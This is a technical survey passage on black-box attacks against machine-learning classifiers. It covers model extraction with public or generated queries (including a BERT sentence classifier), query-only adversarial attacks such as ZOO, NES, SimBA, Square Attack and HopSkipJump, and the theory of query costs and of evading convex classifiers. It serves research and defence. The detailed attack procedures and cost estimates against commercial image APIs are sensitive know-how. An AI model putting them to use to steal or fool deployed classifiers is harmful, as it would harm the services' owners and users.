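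Truong and colleagues conclude that the attacker's pictures need to be close to the target's training data when the task is complex. The results for CIFAR-10 fit this, although CIFAR-100 is a very weak test of unrelated data because both sets come from the same larger collection of small photographs. The results for house numbers fit less well. Photographs of animals and vehicles produced a better copy than handwritten digits did, so visual variety seems to have mattered more than subject.

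Oliynyk and colleagues found similar results in 2025 when they attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers with 180 combinations of substitute design, data, query budget and query-selection method, always using labels alone. Attacks worked better when the attacker's data was more complex than the target's, and generally worse when it was simpler. Attackers with simple data also tended to overestimate their success, presumably because a copy can match the target on easy images and still fail on harder ones.

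Two well-known attacks, Copycat CNN (2018) and Knockoff Nets (2019), send the target large numbers of public images collected for other purposes and train a copy on its outputs. Shafran and colleagues repeated Knockoff Nets with ImageNet pictures against classifiers of indoor scenes, bird species and 256 kinds of everyday object. The public pictures helped considerably when the attacker had little of the target's own data, especially for the indoor scenes and the objects. As the researchers note, ImageNet contains many similar pictures, so it isn't entirely unrelated to the targets' data.

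### Random words

In 2019, Krishna and colleagues copied language models using random queries. Shafran and colleagues, who cite that work, ran their own comparison on a text classifier built from BERT, a publicly available language model. The classifier judges how two sentences relate logically. Shafran and colleagues queried it with random letters, real words in random order, or sentences from Wikipedia.

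Queries made of random letters helped little, much like random noise for photographs, but random words worked surprisingly well. The researchers attribute this to sentences being built from a fairly small dictionary, so a jumble of common words shares many of its components with real text. The target was often as confident about the jumble as about a sentence. Random pixels share no comparable components with a photograph. An attacker who draws the words from Wikipedia is still using natural data, even though the queries make no sense.

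### Queries from a generator

An attacker can also train a second network, a *generator*, to invent the queries. In the method of Truong and colleagues, the generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into a picture, which the attacker gives to both the target and the copy. The generator learns to produce pictures on which the two disagree, and the copy learns to remove the disagreement:

$$\min_S\max_G\;\mathbb{E}_z\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|v_i(G(z))-s_i(G(z))\big| .$$

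Here $v_i$ and $s_i$ are the raw scores that the target and the copy give to class $i$ before converting them to probabilities. The target returns only probabilities, but the logarithm of each equals the raw score plus a constant that is the same for every class. Raw scores average close to zero in the networks the researchers examined, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms from each logarithm nearly recovers the raw scores. Without this step, the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 73.2 per cent accuracy instead of 88.1.

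Training the generator requires knowing how the target's answer changes with the picture. The attacker estimates this by nudging the picture in a random direction and querying again. One direction per picture gives a very poor estimate of the gradient, but it does show whether the nudge increased the disagreement between the copy and the target. When the researchers reversed the estimate at random half of the time, the copy's accuracy never exceeded 20 per cent. Trying more directions improved the estimate but took more queries per picture. A copy needed about 10 million queries to reach 85 per cent accuracy with one direction, and 20 million with ten.

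The finished copies were 95.2 per cent accurate on house numbers after 2 million queries and 88.1 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 after 20 million. The generated pictures did not resemble the training images, so an attacker can copy a photograph classifier without any photographs. However, the CIFAR-10 copy needed about 400 times as many queries as there are pictures in the training set. A ResNet-34, the target's basic design, has about 21 million parameters, so that is also roughly one query per parameter, similar to the rate for equation solving.

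MAZE, a similar attack from about the same time, reached only 45.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Truong and colleagues tried to reproduce it. They say its developers had reported a higher figure and declined to share their code, so the comparison may be unfair to MAZE. The query counts that Truong and colleagues report for their attack leave out the queries used to find good training settings, and the results seemed sensitive to those settings.

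Shafran and colleagues calculated whether an attack using 20 million queries would save money. They estimated that having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would cost no more than $2,400, so the attack is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Google's minimum price in 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, was $0.50 per thousand queries, at which the attack would cost $10,000. This comparison applies to an attacker who wants a cheap classifier; one who wants to fool a particular target might pay more, because a labelling firm can't supply that target's decision boundaries.

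Recent attacks use far fewer queries by starting with a generator already trained on pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues produced artificial pictures with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, and sent at most 45,000 of them to the target. They report results comparable to those of earlier data-free attacks, while using about a hundredth of the queries and only the labels the target returned.

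Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, use the same generator but search for informative pictures. They argue that an untrained generator wastes thousands of queries on noise before it produces anything useful. Their attack explores the compressed representation from which Stable Diffusion makes a picture, looks for points where the target is most uncertain, and queries a cluster of pictures around each one. The uncertainty of an answer is its entropy,

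$$H(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i(x)\log p_i(x),$$

which is highest when all classes are equally likely. With 2,000 queries, the copy agreed with a house-number classifier 52.1 per cent of the time, over 16 per cent better than the best attacks with untrained generators.

This takes far fewer queries, but the copy is poor, disagreeing with its target on almost half of the test pictures. The set-up is also inconsistent, because Thesia and Suthar say that the target returns only its top class, but the search needs probabilities. A single label has an entropy of zero whatever the picture, so entropy could not guide the search. The 52.1 per cent is therefore doubtful as a result for label-only access.

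### How much the real data contributes

When an attack mixes several kinds of query, it is hard to tell which kind made it succeed. To separate them, Shafran and colleagues compared attackers who had different shares of the target's training set. The simplest attacker queried the target only with the training examples they had. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, the copy was 79.21 per cent accurate, and with half of it 92.09 per cent, compared with 95.54 per cent for the target. For the sentence classifier, the figures were 77.85 and 81.94 per cent, compared with 83.64 per cent for the target.

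They then let the attacker fill the remaining budget, up to the size of the training set, with other queries. The table gives the accuracy of some of the CIFAR-10 copies.

| Share of the training set | Other queries | From labels | From probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 1% | House numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 10% | Noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

An attacker with 500 real pictures gained a lot from the extra queries, more from photographs than from noise. With 5,000 real pictures, noise added only about 3 points. An attacker with half of the training set gained at most 1.4 points from any of the additional sources. Once the attacker has a fair amount of real data, that data accounts for most of the attack's success, and how the attacker chooses further queries matters little.

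The target's answers were little more useful for training a copy than ordinary labels. Copies trained on its probabilities, on its labels and on the true labels were almost equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. Biggio and colleagues had found the same with PDF files ten years earlier. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the target mostly serves as a labelling service, and not always the cheapest one. For an attacker who only wants to fool the target, this suggests training the substitute on correctly labelled data, if such data is available, without sending any queries.

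The size of the target made little difference either. A ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50 were about equally hard to copy, whereas equation solving would take more queries for each additional parameter. The difficulty of the task mattered more. Five per cent of the training set was enough to make a good copy of a classifier that reads house numbers or one that judges whether film reviews are positive. Oliynyk and colleagues reach the same view and recommend matching the substitute to the complexity of the data, not of the target. They also found that copies reproduce the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes, so a more accurate target is easier to imitate. This again suggests that a copy learns the task more than the particular model.

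To test why out-of-distribution queries help, Shafran and colleagues modified the target to answer normally when it was confident and to give a consistent but misleading answer when it was not. Noise, unrelated pictures and generated queries then helped much less, and sometimes made the copy worse than it was with no extra queries. This matches the example of the bent boundary, where queries in the wrong place are useful only if the target behaves there as it does on natural inputs. The modification was a diagnostic tool and would be impractical in a real service, because one of the stricter settings cut the target's own accuracy from 95.5 to 60.4 per cent.

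The study's "prior knowledge" consists of actual training examples, so it doesn't separate the benefit of having those examples from the benefit of having similar ones. The researchers expect that different pictures from the same source could work equally well. Earlier experiments support this expectation. Demontis and colleagues trained substitutes and targets on separate sets of digit images, and the attacks still transferred. Access to the training examples themselves therefore seems to be the least important of the three kinds of data.

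### What pretrained models bring with them

An attack with a pretrained generator is "data-free" only in the sense that the attacker collects no pictures for it. Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous collection of captioned pictures from the web, and it gives the attacker a way to choose where in the input space to query, which the attacker lacks in the counting argument. The attacker also has to know or guess the target's classes to generate pictures of the right things.

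A pretrained substitute also draws on the data used to pretrain it. Two of the three substitute designs in the 2025 study began with weights from ImageNet, which contains many pictures of the kinds of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. In the DiMEx experiments, the target itself started from ImageNet weights. A target may be easier to copy when it and the substitute were pretrained on the same data. Thesia and Suthar cite a 2025 analysis by Raj and colleagues, who found that classifiers adapted from large public models were easier to steal than ordinary convolutional networks, because the attacker's model and the target share features. Similarly, Oliynyk and colleagues found that substitutes trained from scratch imitated a target trained from scratch better than they imitated a pretrained target.

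By this standard, the attack by Truong and colleagues is much closer to data-free, since its generator started with random weights. The attack still used a convolutional network, a design that suits pictures. An attacker without real pictures also could not have measured the copy's accuracy on them, which makes it harder to choose good settings or know when to stop.

The attacks are still practical, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion or an ImageNet classifier, but the results apply less widely. Researchers often justify data-free attacks by pointing to medical or industrial classifiers, for which no similar public pictures exist. Yet Truong and colleagues tested theirs on house numbers and small photographs, and Thesia and Suthar used those along with traffic signs and other everyday objects. A generator trained on web pictures is probably much worse at producing scans of a rare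 disease, so an attacker there might again need millions of queries.

Most evasion attacks don't require the attacker to work without natural data. Someone who wants a classifier to misread a particular picture already has that picture, just as a malware writer has the malware. With about a hundred more like it, they can start the training loop of Papernot and colleagues, which produced transferable adversarial examples even from hand-drawn digits. It is unknown whether a copy of the classifier trained on noise or generated pictures would work as well, because the studies of such copies measured how well the copies classify, not how well their adversarial examples transfer.

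## How are classifiers attacked by queries alone?

An attacker can search for adversarial examples by querying the target directly. This requires no training data, and the examples don't have to transfer from a substitute to the target. But the attacker needs new queries for every picture, whereas an attacker with a trained substitute can produce any number of adversarial examples without further queries.

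### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can measure the target's gradient one component at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise component $i$ of the picture slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two results:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 at component $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is 0.0001. The attacker computes $L$ from the returned probabilities and tries to lower it. In an untargeted attack, $L$ is the log-probability of the correct class minus the log-probability of the most likely other class. The attack uses logarithms because a trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the probabilities of the others change very little.

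Each component takes two queries, so one full gradient for Inception v3, with its 268,203 inputs, takes 536,406. ZOO avoids this by picking 128 components at random, estimating their derivatives with 256 queries, and updating only those:

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i-\eta\,\hat g_i .$$

In practice the attack uses Adam, a common training method that adapts the step $\eta$ to each component's earlier gradients. It penalises the length of the perturbation instead of capping it. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it searched only perturbations of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them to full size.

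ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 88.9 per cent of 150 photographs, using at most 1,500 updates, or 384,000 queries, per photograph. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried to make the network classify a bagel as a grand piano. They chose this picture because a search at 32 by 32 pixels had failed to make the network misclassify it. They enlarged the search to 64 and then 128 pixels a side during the attack, which first succeeded after 15,227 updates, or about 3.9 million queries.

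In return, the attacker gets reliability. On CIFAR-10, ZOO made the classifier output a chosen wrong class in 96.8 per cent of attempts. Attacks through a substitute trained by Papernot and colleagues' method succeeded at most 11.5 per cent of the time, even though the substitute had the target's own architecture.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, change all the components at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds random noise to the picture and gives more weight to noise that raises the score. For a targeted attack, let $P(x)$ be the probability of the chosen class. The attacker draws $m$ vectors $u_j$ of normally distributed noise and computes

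$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[P(x+\sigma u_j)-P(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j .$$

For small $\sigma$, the bracket is about $2\sigma\,g^\top u_j$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Each term therefore contributes $(g^\top u_j)\,u_j$, which averages to $g$ because the noise components are independent with variance 1. The attacker then adds $\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$ to the picture and clips the result, as in the iterated gradient sign method.

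Each estimate used 50 noisy pictures, made from 25 noise vectors and their opposites. Fifty queries give very little information about a gradient with 268,203 components, so any one estimate is poor. But the errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, while the true gradient contributes to every step. The median attack on Inception v3 took 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

A later refinement, the bandit attack, reuses information from earlier estimates. It exploits the spatial structure of images and the similarity between successive gradients, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026).

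### Random search

The attacker can also skip the gradient and simply try changes. In Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, the attack (SimBA) picks a random direction $q$ and adds a small step along it. If the probability of the correct class falls, it keeps the step. Otherwise it tries the opposite step, and if that fails too it drops the direction:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha q,\qquad \alpha\in\{+s,\,-s,\,0\}.$$

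Guo and colleagues reason that when the decision boundary is close, the attacker need not choose a direction carefully. They tested random directions $q$ on a ResNet-50. Adding or subtracting $q$ lowered the probability 73 per cent of the time when $q$ was one colour of a single pixel, and 98 per cent of the time when it was a smooth wave pattern across the whole picture.

The directions are all at right angles to each other and the attack uses each only once, so no step undoes an earlier one. By Pythagoras, the perturbation's length after $T$ steps of size $s$ is at most $s\sqrt T$. The step size was 0.2, and each step took 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average. With single pixels as the directions, the median untargeted attack took 944 queries, which is about 650 steps and a length of at most 5.1. With wave patterns, the median fell to 582 queries.

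Forcing the classifier to choose a particular class was harder. Changing single pixels took a median of 7,038 queries but succeeded on every picture. Adding wave patterns took a median of 4,854 queries but still failed on about 2.5 per cent of pictures after 60,000. Restricting the directions in which a picture can be changed speeds up most attacks but can make a few impossible.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, make much larger changes. Under a per-component budget $\varepsilon$, their attack works as follows:

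1. The attacker covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and shifts each colour in each stripe by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, gives the whole square a new shift of $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ from the original picture.
3. The attacker queries the result $x'$ and keeps it only if it lowers the margin $M$, the correct class's score minus the highest other score:

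$$x_{t+1}=\begin{cases}x' & \text{if } M(x')<M(x_t),\\ x_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stops at the first misclassification.

SimBA judges a change only by its effect on the correct class's probability. Square Attack uses the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, so it can also accept a change that raises a rival class's score. It keeps nearly every component of the perturbation at the maximum allowed size throughout, so each trial uses almost all of the permitted change. Its first squares cover 5 per cent of the picture, which is about 50 pixels a side on a 224 × 224 image.

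The attack changes squares of pixels because convolutional filters are square. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square contains the most complete filter windows. In their tests on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.05, changing scattered pixels independently took a mean of 401 queries, while changing squares with a single sign per colour took 73.

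On VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, because the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images before any search began. Ordinary noise of this size is seldom so effective, so part of the attack's efficiency comes from what its designers already knew about convolutional networks.

Random search also has the advantage that misleading gradients don't affect it. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained against changes limited in each component, but they limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 2. A gradient attack with full access and 100 random starts left the network with 59.8 per cent accuracy. Square Attack, with at most 10,000 queries per digit, left it with 16.7 per cent.

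### Following the boundary with labels

When a classifier returns only labels, most small changes to a picture leave the label the same and so give the attacker no signal. Boundary attacks therefore start with a picture that the classifier already labels differently from the original, then move it closer to the original. An untargeted attack can start from the original plus heavy noise, while a targeted attack starts from a picture of the chosen class.

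Brendel and colleagues published the first well-known method of this kind, the Boundary Attack, in 2018. As Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe it, each step draws a random perturbation $\eta_t$ that brings the current picture closer to the original:

$$x_{t+1}=\begin{cases}x_t+\eta_t & \text{if the target still misclassifies it},\\ x_t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

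A rejected perturbation leaves the attacker where they were, although the answer did reveal which side of the boundary the trial fell on. HopSkipJump uses that information. Suppose $x_t$ lies on the boundary, and let $\varphi(x)$ be $+1$ if the target misclassifies $x$ and $-1$ if it does not. The attacker queries $B$ points at a small distance $r$ from $x_t$ in random directions $u_b$ of length 1, and computes

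$$v=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi(x_t+ru_b)\,u_b .$$

Close up, the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of the points land on each side. The attack adds the directions that land on the misclassified side and subtracts the others. Their components parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, which leaves a direction perpendicular to it, called the boundary's *normal*. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the average estimate approaches the right direction as $r$ approaches zero. Their bound on the error contains $r^2d^2$, so larger pictures need a smaller $r$.

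The attacker then moves along $v$, further into the misclassified region, and returns towards the original picture $x^*$ until reaching the boundary again:

$$x_{t+1}=\alpha_t x^*+(1-\alpha_t)\Big(x_t+\xi_t\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}\Big).$$

The step size is $\xi_t$, and the attacker finds $\alpha_t$ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the boundary. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the line's length. The comparison *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump succeeds more often and with smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack.

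Most of HopSkipJump's queries go into estimating the normal, and the adversarial picture does not improve while the attacker sends them. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020), in *SurFree*, spend nothing on this estimate and try more directions instead. Let $R$ be the distance from the original $x^*$ to the current boundary point, $u$ the unit vector towards that point, and $v$ a random unit vector at right angles to $u$. The attacker tries pictures of the form

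$$z(\theta)=x^*+R\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta\,u+\sin\theta\,v).$$

If the target misclassifies $z(\theta)$, the distance from the original falls from $R$ to $R\cos\theta$. An angle of 18 degrees shortens it by 5 per cent. The candidates lie on a circle whose diameter runs from the original to the boundary point. When the boundary is flat, the closest misclassified point in the plane of $u$ and $v$ is also on this circle, and if one angle succeeds, so does every smaller angle on the same side. The attacker can therefore try large angles first, in both directions, and refine the first success by binary search. If no angle works, they draw another $v$.

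Maho and colleagues report that the perturbation shrinks faster than with earlier label attacks over the first few hundred to a thousand queries. They also point out that researchers studying how to remove digital watermarks used most of these ideas from 1997 onwards. A watermark detector is a two-class classifier, and an attacker who could run it but not see inside it faced the same problem.

### Query counts from 2017 to 2019

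The table gives historical published counts for undefended ImageNet classifiers. The target is Inception v3 wherever $d$ is 268,203. Budgets and lengths assume pixel values from 0 to 1. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the last four rows with a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Access | $d$ | Goal | Budget | Success | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 268,203 | Any wrong class | None (mean length 1.2) | 88.9% | At most 384,000 |
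| NES | Scores | 268,203 | Chosen class | 0.05 per component | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| NES | Top class and its score | 268,203 | Chosen class | 0.05 per component | 93.6% | Median 49,624 |
| NES | Label | 268,203 | Chosen class | 0.05 per component | 90% | Median 2.7 million |
| SimBA, pixels | Scores | 150,528 | Chosen class | None (steps of 0.2) | 100% | Median 7,038 |
| SimBA, waves | Scores | 268,203 | Any wrong class | Length 5 | 64.5% | Median 564, mean 651 |
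| Bandit attack | Scores | 268,203 | Any wrong class | 0.05 per component | 96.6% | Median 218, mean 957 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 268,203 | Any wrong class | 0.05 per component | 99.7% | Median 24, mean 197 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 268,203 | Any wrong class | Length 5 | 92.9% | Median 385, mean 1,100 |

For attacks with score access, the number of queries fell from hundreds of thousands with ZOO to a few hundred with Square Attack in about two years. Better search explains only part of this drop. ZOO looked for the smallest perturbation it could find, and its successful perturbations had a mean length of 1.2. Square Attack's budget of 0.05 per component allows a length of up to 25.9 on the same pictures, more than twenty times as much. ZOO's query count is also a maximum rather than an average.

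The NES figure and SimBA's 7,038 queries are for the harder task of producing a chosen class. With single pixels, SimBA needed about seven times as many queries for that task as for producing any wrong class, so neither figure is comparable with the untargeted rows. The fairest comparison is between the bandit attack and Square Attack at 0.05, which have the same network, budget, goal and query limit. Square Attack used a mean of 197 queries, about a fifth of the bandit attack's 957.

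Even within one experiment, mean query counts can be misleading when they include only successful attacks. At a length of 5, SimBA's mean was 651 and Square Attack's was 1,100, but Square Attack succeeded on many difficult pictures that SimBA failed on. On the pictures where SimBA, Square Attack and the bandit attack all succeeded, SimBA's mean was 647 and Square Attack's was 352.

### The cost of seeing only labels

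The three NES rows share a network, a budget and a goal, so comparing them isolates the effect of access better than any comparison between different attacks. The median number of queries was about 230 times higher when the attacker saw only the label than when it saw all the scores.

When the target returns only its top class, the attacker learns nothing about the chosen class unless that class comes first. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues therefore start from an image of the chosen class and gradually blend in the original image, while keeping the chosen class on top. When the target also returned the top class's score, this took about four times as many queries as the attack that used the scores of all the classes.

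When the target doesn't return even that score, they replace it with the share of 50 slightly noisy copies of the input that the target still assigns to the chosen class. Each score then takes 50 queries instead of one. Multiplying 49,624 queries by 50 gives about 2.5 million, close to the 2.7 million they measured.

This method uses labels inefficiently, and boundary attacks need far fewer. Maho and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack took around a million queries per ImageNet picture, HopSkipJump took tens of thousands, and the best method before SurFree took several thousand. By then score attacks needed fewer than a thousand, so the gap between the two kinds of attack in 2020 was closer to tenfold than two-hundredfold.

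The tenfold figure is only a rough guide because the two kinds of attack stop at different points. A boundary attack starts from a misclassified picture, and its query count depends on how close to the original the researchers require it to come. Score attacks usually start within a fixed limit on how much the picture may change and stop at the first misclassification.

Google charged $1.50 per thousand image queries in 2019, according to Guo and colleagues. At that price, the label attack's 2.7 million queries would cost about $4,000 for one picture, and Square Attack's 197 would cost about 30 cents. Google's limit at the time was 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, so the label attack would also have taken 25 hours.

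Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues also attacked Google's image classifier, which returned a varying number of classes with scores that were not probabilities. Using the method for incomplete scores, they made it label a photograph of skiers "dog" by changing each component by at most 0.1.

### Results from 2026

Javeri and colleagues ran several score attacks on undefended classifiers as a baseline for testing a defence. They limited the attacker to 1,000 queries, a tenth of the usual limit in the earlier studies. The attacker could change each component by at most 0.05. Square Attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 99.5 per cent of ImageNet pictures, with a mean of 134 queries per success. On CIFAR-10 it fooled a ResNet-18 on 99.4 per cent of pictures, with a mean of 112 queries.

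The mean of 134 queries is higher than the 73 that Andriushchenko and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50 in 2019 at the same budget. The stricter limit cannot explain the difference, because excluding the longest searches lowers the average. The two studies may have used different versions of the ResNet weights, and the older version is easier to fool.

Vision transformers were somewhat more resistant. The bandit attack's success rate was 87.1 per cent on the ResNet-50, with a mean of 252 queries, and 76.5 per cent on the transformer ViT-B/16, with a mean of 320. Square Attack's success rate fell much less, to 97.9 per cent on the transformer. Its designers had justified the squares by the shape of convolutional filters, which this transformer doesn't have. The transformer does cut the picture into square patches, which may be why square changes still work, but Javeri and colleagues did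 not test other shapes.

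## Why does the number of queries grow with the number of inputs?

A query attack has to find out how to change a picture with thousands of components, and each query reveals something about only one direction. How fast the number of queries grows with the input dimension $d$ depends on the attacker's goal. Measuring one gradient takes a number of queries proportional to $d$, while copying an arbitrary classifier over its whole input space takes a number exponential in $d$. An attacker who only wants one adversarial example may not have to do either.

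### The cost of one gradient

With score access, an attacker can measure the slope of the loss in any direction $u$ of length 1, just as ZOO does for a single component:

$$\frac{L(x+hu)-L(x-hu)}{2h}\approx g^\top u ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $x$ and $h$ is small. Measuring all $d$ components this way takes $2d$ queries. The attacker can save almost half of them by querying $x$ once and comparing every other answer with that one, for a total of $d+1$, although the error is then proportional to $h$ instead of $h^2$. In general the attacker can't save more than that. Close to $x$ the loss is nearly linear, with $d$ unknown slopes and one unknown constant, and each query supplies one equation.

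Attackers seldom need the whole gradient, though. Suppose the attacker picks $q$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_q$ at right angles to one another, measures the slope in each, and combines the results:

$$\hat g=\sum_{j=1}^{q}(g^\top u_j)\,u_j .$$

The squared cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is

$$R^2=\sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{(g^\top u_j)^2}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

If the attacker went on to measure all $d$ directions, the $d$ terms would add up to 1, by Pythagoras. Because the directions are random, every term has the same average, which must be $1/d$. Therefore

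$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]=\frac{q}{d}.$$

The cosine alignment $R$ is about $\sqrt{q/d}$, so reaching $R = 0.5$ takes about $d/4$ directions. As with transferred perturbations, a small Euclidean step achieves a fraction $R$ of the loss increase that an attacker with full access would get. A gradient sign step achieves about the same fraction if the gradient's components are roughly normally distributed.

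| Input dimension | Directions for a cosine of 0.1 | Directions for a cosine of 0.5 | Queries for a cosine of 0.5, at two per direction | Queries for the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 8 | 196 | 392 | 1,568 |
| 3,072 | 31 | 768 | 1,536 | 6,144 |
| 150,528 | 1,505 | 37,632 | 75,264 | 301,056 |

The cosine varies little around these values. With 196 directions on a digit image, it usually falls between 0.45 and 0.54.

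No method does better than $q/d$ on average if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient's direction beforehand. After $q$ measurements, the unmeasured part of the gradient is equally likely to point any way in the remaining $d-q$ dimensions, so no new direction is a better choice than another. An attacker can do better only by knowing something about the gradient, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes.

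NES draws its directions independently, so they overlap slightly. With $m$ such directions, the squared cosine is about $m/(m+d)$, and a cosine of 0.5 takes $d/3$ directions instead of the $d/4$ needed when they are orthogonal. The 25 directions that NES used for each step on Inception v3 give a cosine of about 0.01. The median attack used 5,775 directions in total. Even if the gradient had stayed the same and the attacker had pooled every measurement, the cosine would have been only about 0.15. The attack still succeeded on nearly every picture, presumably because it could change each component by up to 0.05, far more than an attacker with the exact gradient would have needed.

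### The cost of a whole search

NES moves the picture after every poor estimate instead of waiting for a good one. To know what this costs in total, one has to know how well many poor estimates add up. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked this out for convex functions, which have no local minimum other than the global one. In their problem, the searcher wants to minimise the average of $F(\theta;X)$ over random samples $X$. At each step the searcher sees two values of $F$ for the same sample and forms the estimate

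$$\hat g=\frac{F(\theta+uz;X)-F(\theta;X)}{u}\,z ,$$

where $u$ is a small number and $z$ is a random vector of length $\sqrt d$. As $u$ shrinks, the average of $\hat g$ approaches the true gradient. But its squared length is on average $d$ times that of the gradient, because most of $\hat g$ is noise at right angles to it. The searcher has to take steps $\sqrt d$ times smaller to keep this noise under control.

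Suppose that the search region has radius $r$ and the gradient's typical length is at most $G$. After $T$ steps, the loss exceeds its minimum by no more than about

$$2rG\sqrt{\frac{d}{T}},$$

compared with an error of order $rG/\sqrt T$ for a searcher who sees the full gradient. To bring the error down to $e$, the searcher therefore needs on the order of $d/e^2$ steps instead of $1/e^2$. The factor of $\sqrt d$ in the error becomes a factor of $d$ in the number of queries, the same linear growth as for a single gradient. Earlier analyses had given an error proportional to $d$, which would have meant $d^2$ times as many steps.

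Duchi and colleagues also prove that no other method that sees two values per step can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. For any such method, there is a problem on which its expected error is at least $rG\sqrt{d/T}/24$ once $T\ge d$.

Averaging $m$ directions at each step multiplies the full-gradient error by about $\sqrt{1+d/m}$, which is the inverse of the typical cosine for independent directions. With $m=d$ the penalty nearly disappears, but every step then takes about $d$ queries. For a fixed total of $N$ queries, the error is of order

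$$rG\sqrt{\frac{d+m}{N}},$$

which hardly depends on $m$ as long as $m$ is well below $d$. The searcher gains nothing by refining the estimate before moving, so 25 directions per step was not an unreasonable choice for NES.

Both values in a pair must come from the same random sample. If the searcher sees only one value per sample, the noise does not cancel in the difference, and the number of steps for some problems grows at least as $d^2/e^2$. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input avoids this problem. Kinks in the loss, which are common in neural networks, are a smaller problem. Duchi and colleagues handle them by randomly shifting the point around which they measure the slope, which raises the error by at most a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$.

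These rates can't predict how many queries an attack on a particular picture will need, because a network's loss is not convex and an attack stops at the first misclassification instead of continuing to the minimum. The lower bound also depends on noise, because the hard problems in its proof are linear functions whose slopes change at random from sample to sample. If a classifier's loss were linear and free of noise, $d+1$ queries would reveal its gradient exactly, and the attacker could finish in one step. Even then, the number of queries would grow linearly with $d$, unless a rough estimate of the gradient were enough for the attack to succeed.

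### Where exponential costs come from

The number of queries an attack needs grows exponentially, like the number of possible inputs, only if the attacker wants to copy an arbitrary function everywhere or is searching for a rare input with nothing to indicate where it lies.

An attacker who guesses directions instead of measuring slopes faces a similar problem. For large $d$, the probability that a random direction has a cosine of at least $c$ with the gradient is approximately

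$$\frac{(1-c^2)^{(d-1)/2}}{c\sqrt{2\pi d}} .$$

For a digit image, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.5 with the gradient is about 1 in $10^{50}$. An attacker can reach the same cosine by measuring the slope in 196 random directions and combining the results, because every measurement improves the estimate a little instead of being discarded like a wrong guess.

### Evading linear and convex classifiers

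Labels don't directly reveal a classifier's slopes. Theorems about simple classifiers show that, for an attacker who sees only labels, whether the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, $d$, depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. Lowd and Meek posed the problem in 2005 for spam filters. Their spammer has a message that the filter detects and a harmless one that it lets through, and wants the smallest change to the spam that gets it past the filter. When the filter is linear, the spammer can find a point on its boundary and then run a binary search along each feature to recover the weights. The number of queries is proportional to $d$ times the number of steps in a binary search.

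In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended this to filters for which either the detected inputs or the undetected ones form a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear filters qualify, as do anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour. Recovering the boundary of an arbitrary convex region takes exponentially many queries, according to a 2009 result by Rademacher and Goyal, but Nelson and colleagues show that evading the filter can take far fewer.

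Suppose that the detected region is convex and that the size of a change is the sum of the changes to all features, each weighted by how much the attacker minds altering it. The attacker picks a size $C$ and queries the $2d$ inputs that raise or lower a single feature by a change of that size. If the filter detects all of them, convexity implies that it also detects every other change of size $C$ or less, because those changes lie between the ones the attacker tried. If the filter misses one, the attacker has an evasion of size $C$. A binary search over $C$ then approximates the size of the smallest evasion.

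Let $C^+$ be a cost at which the attacker knows that no evasion exists and $C^-$ the cost of a known evasion. To get within a factor of $1+\eta$ of the cheapest evasion, the search needs

$$\ell=\left\lceil\log_2\frac{\log_2(C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\eta)}\right\rceil$$

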